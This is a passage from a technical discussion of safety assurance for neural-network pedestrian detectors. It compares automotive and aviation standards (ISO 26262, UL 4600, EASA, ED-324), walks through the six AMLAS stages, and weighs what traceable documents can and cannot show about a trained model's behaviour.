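| Partial behavioural specification | Adapted (6.4.1ML): the original clauses assume complete behaviour | Adapted: engineers have to turn triggering conditions into constraints | As written: a constraint can be an AI safety requirement | As written: it can support the argument |
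| Data requirements | Adapted (6.4.1ML, 6.4.8ML): the original has no rules for training data | Adapted: engineers have to turn scenarios into requirements on images | As written: each one traces to an AI safety requirement | As written: the case has to explain why the data suit the ODD |
| Verified dataset | Adapted (MLDS1 to MLDS3) | Adapted: scenario coverage has to become image coverage | As written: the document has its own verification step for datasets | As written: the case has to address the remaining gaps |
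| Trained model | Not met: nobody can trace its parameters to requirements, and known failures remain | As written for risks that tests can measure; not met by tests alone at 10⁻⁸ per hour | As written for error rates that tests can support; not met by tests alone at 10⁻⁸ per hour | As written if the evidence supports the claim; tests alone can't support 10⁻⁸ per hour |

| Level | EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | ED-324/ARP6983, Draft 7 |
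|---|---|---|
| Component safety requirement | As written: it follows from the safety assessment of the system | As written: the system level allocates it to the learned part |
| Model requirement | As written (LM-02): the applicant chooses the metrics | As written: the draft accepts performance thresholds |
| Partial behavioural specification | As written for invariants, which support robustness; adapted for other constraints | Adapted: it can express a requirement on the learned part, but the draft's data-driven process doesn't depend on one |
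| Data requirements | As written (DA-04) | As written: the data process includes quality criteria |
| Verified dataset | As written (DM-08), with thresholds that the applicant has to justify | As written: verification includes the datasets |
| Trained model | As written up to level C; not accepted at A or B | As written up to level C; not accepted at A or B |

The verdicts on ED-324 are provisional because the text may change before publication.

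A row of "as written" does not mean the evidence is strong. UL 4600 is easy to satisfy in this sense because it lets the developer set every threshold, so an inattentive assessor could pass a weak threshold with a persuasive defence. The ISO 26262 column has the worst results partly because its requirements are the most specific.

A carmaker also can't choose the most favourable column, because ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't replace the other two ISO documents. To deal with the "not met" in the bottom row, engineers can allocate the most demanding part of the safety requirement to a component that does satisfy the software rules, such as the programmed obstacle detector described earlier, and use the network for the rest.

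### How AMLAS links the levels

A safety case has to connect the levels, which a table of verdicts covers one at a time. AMLAS, developed at the University of York, gives a procedure for connecting them. It is guidance rather than a standard, but Bezzecchi and colleagues list it among the sources the ED-324 committee considered.

The method has six stages. In each stage, the team produces specified documents, then uses them to fill in the project-specific blanks in an argument pattern, a diagram with a claim at the top, supporting claims below it and evidence at the bottom. The SMIRK team's 34 published documents include the inputs, results, patterns and finished arguments of all six stages.

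| Stage | Level | Main documents | What the argument must establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Component safety requirement | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | The requirement controls the component's contribution to the hazard |
| 2. Safety requirements | Model requirement | Measurable requirements on performance and robustness; results of their validation | A model that meets them will meet the component requirement |
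| 3. Data management | Data requirements and verified dataset | Data requirements and their justification; three datasets; a log of how the team made them | The data are sufficient for the model requirement, and the datasets meet the data requirements |
| 4. Model learning | Trained model | The model; a development log; internal test results | The team chose and trained the model suitably |
| 5. Model verification | Trained model | Independent test or proof results; a log | The model meets its requirements on data it has not learned from |
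| 6. Deployment | The model within the system | A log of erroneous behaviour; operating scenarios; integration tests | The system stays safe with the real component and its known errors |

For the car that has to stop for people at a crossing, engineers state in stage 1 that it must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 m away. They don't mention neural networks, because the hazard is the same whatever technology detects the person. In stage 2 they turn this requirement into limits on missed frames and position error. If these limits allow all the missed frames to occur in a row, the safety argument fails at this stage, however good the later evidence is.

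Stage 3 has two links. The justification report explains why data with the required properties should be enough, and the validation results show that the gathered images have those properties. If a dataset has no pelican crossings, the second link fails when the requirements include them, and the first is faulty when they don't.

The development log in stage 4 records why the team chose its type of model and how it set the training options. An assessor can use the log to spot a poor choice, but not to confirm that the network learned what the team intended. The evidence for that comes from verification in stage 5, which is therefore the most important stage for the trained model.

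Stage 6 matters more than its position suggests because the model in the car may differ from the one the team tested. Engineers often store the model's parameters with fewer digits so that it can run on a small on-board computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that examining individual hardware and software items cannot show whether the installed version still matches the trained one, so engineers have to check this in the integrated system. LM-06 covers the same risk, and clause 9.4.6 of ISO 26262 requires the test environment to match the target as closely as possible.

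AMLAS has no stage or document for partial behavioural specifications. Invariants fit under the robustness requirements of stage 2, but a sufficient condition such as the one about arms and legs has no obvious place. A team that follows both AMLAS and 6.4.1ML should add its constraints to stage 2 and test them in stage 5.

A complete set of AMLAS documents doesn't guarantee a sound argument. The SMIRK team produced all of them, yet its test report used a looser limit on repeated misses than the written requirement set. An assessor can find such a fault by comparing the numbers in the two documents, but not by using a checklist to confirm that both exist.

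### Traceable documents and untraceable behaviour

The main objection to judging a network by levels of specification is that the links between levels only connect documents. Engineers can trace a quota of wheelchair users to a model requirement and then to the hazard of hitting a pedestrian, but they can't trace the network's output for a particular wheelchair user to that quota. The committee behind ED-324 accepts this premise and writes in its slides that the low-level design a machine develops "is not directly traceable to functional needs".

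Retraining shows how strong the objection is. Salay and colleagues note that training can give a different result each time, even with the same data. Suppose a team trains two networks from different random starting values, and each misses 100 of 10,000 test pedestrians, but only 40 pedestrians are missed by both. Both networks have the same hazard analysis, requirements, dataset and verified links. Whether the car detects the 120 people missed by only one network depends on the random start, and nothing in the documents explains the difference.

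Defenders can reply that standards don't demand proof of behaviour from ordinary software either. ISO 26262 relies on rigorous development instead of a measured failure rate. DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, states that developing software to a given level does not assign it a failure rate. If careful methods are enough for a million lines of braking code, which nobody can test exhaustively, careful data collection and training should also count as some evidence of safety.

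The reply is right that traceability has never guaranteed safe behaviour, as the airbag that fired at a pothole showed. But it understates what the process for ordinary software includes. Reviewers read the code, trace each part to a requirement and remove parts that have none. When a test fails, a programmer can find the cause and correct it. These steps examine the finished product, and they are the part of the process that is unavailable for a neural network.

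Conventional methods have also been used in cars and aircraft for decades. Nobody has comparable experience with data requirements and learning assurance, and Bezzecchi and colleagues cite limited operating experience as one reason EASA refuses to consider levels A and B for now. Rigour is persuasive when past projects show that it leads to few failures. With a trained detector, the team usually knows of failures already, because the detector makes errors on the test set.

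The objection therefore defeats a safety case that relies on the documents alone, but it is weaker against one that uses them to decide what to measure. A recall figure means little until someone has derived the threshold from a hazard, specified the conditions and shown that the test images represent them. The levels provide that context for the test results, which are the evidence about behaviour. The two networks with different misses could both be acceptable if the requirement tolerates a 1% miss rate, the misses don't cluster during one person's approach or in one group of people, and the car can cope with them.

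An assessor can apply this by asking for a measured result on the installed model for each component safety requirement, with its confidence level and separate figures for the groups and conditions most at risk. This is close to what the FAA expects. For a level D warning, it is feasible to gather the necessary evidence. For a driverless car whose detector alone would have to prevent collisions with no more than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, traceable paperwork cannot replace the 300 million failure-free hours. The safety case then needs another component to meet part of the requirement.
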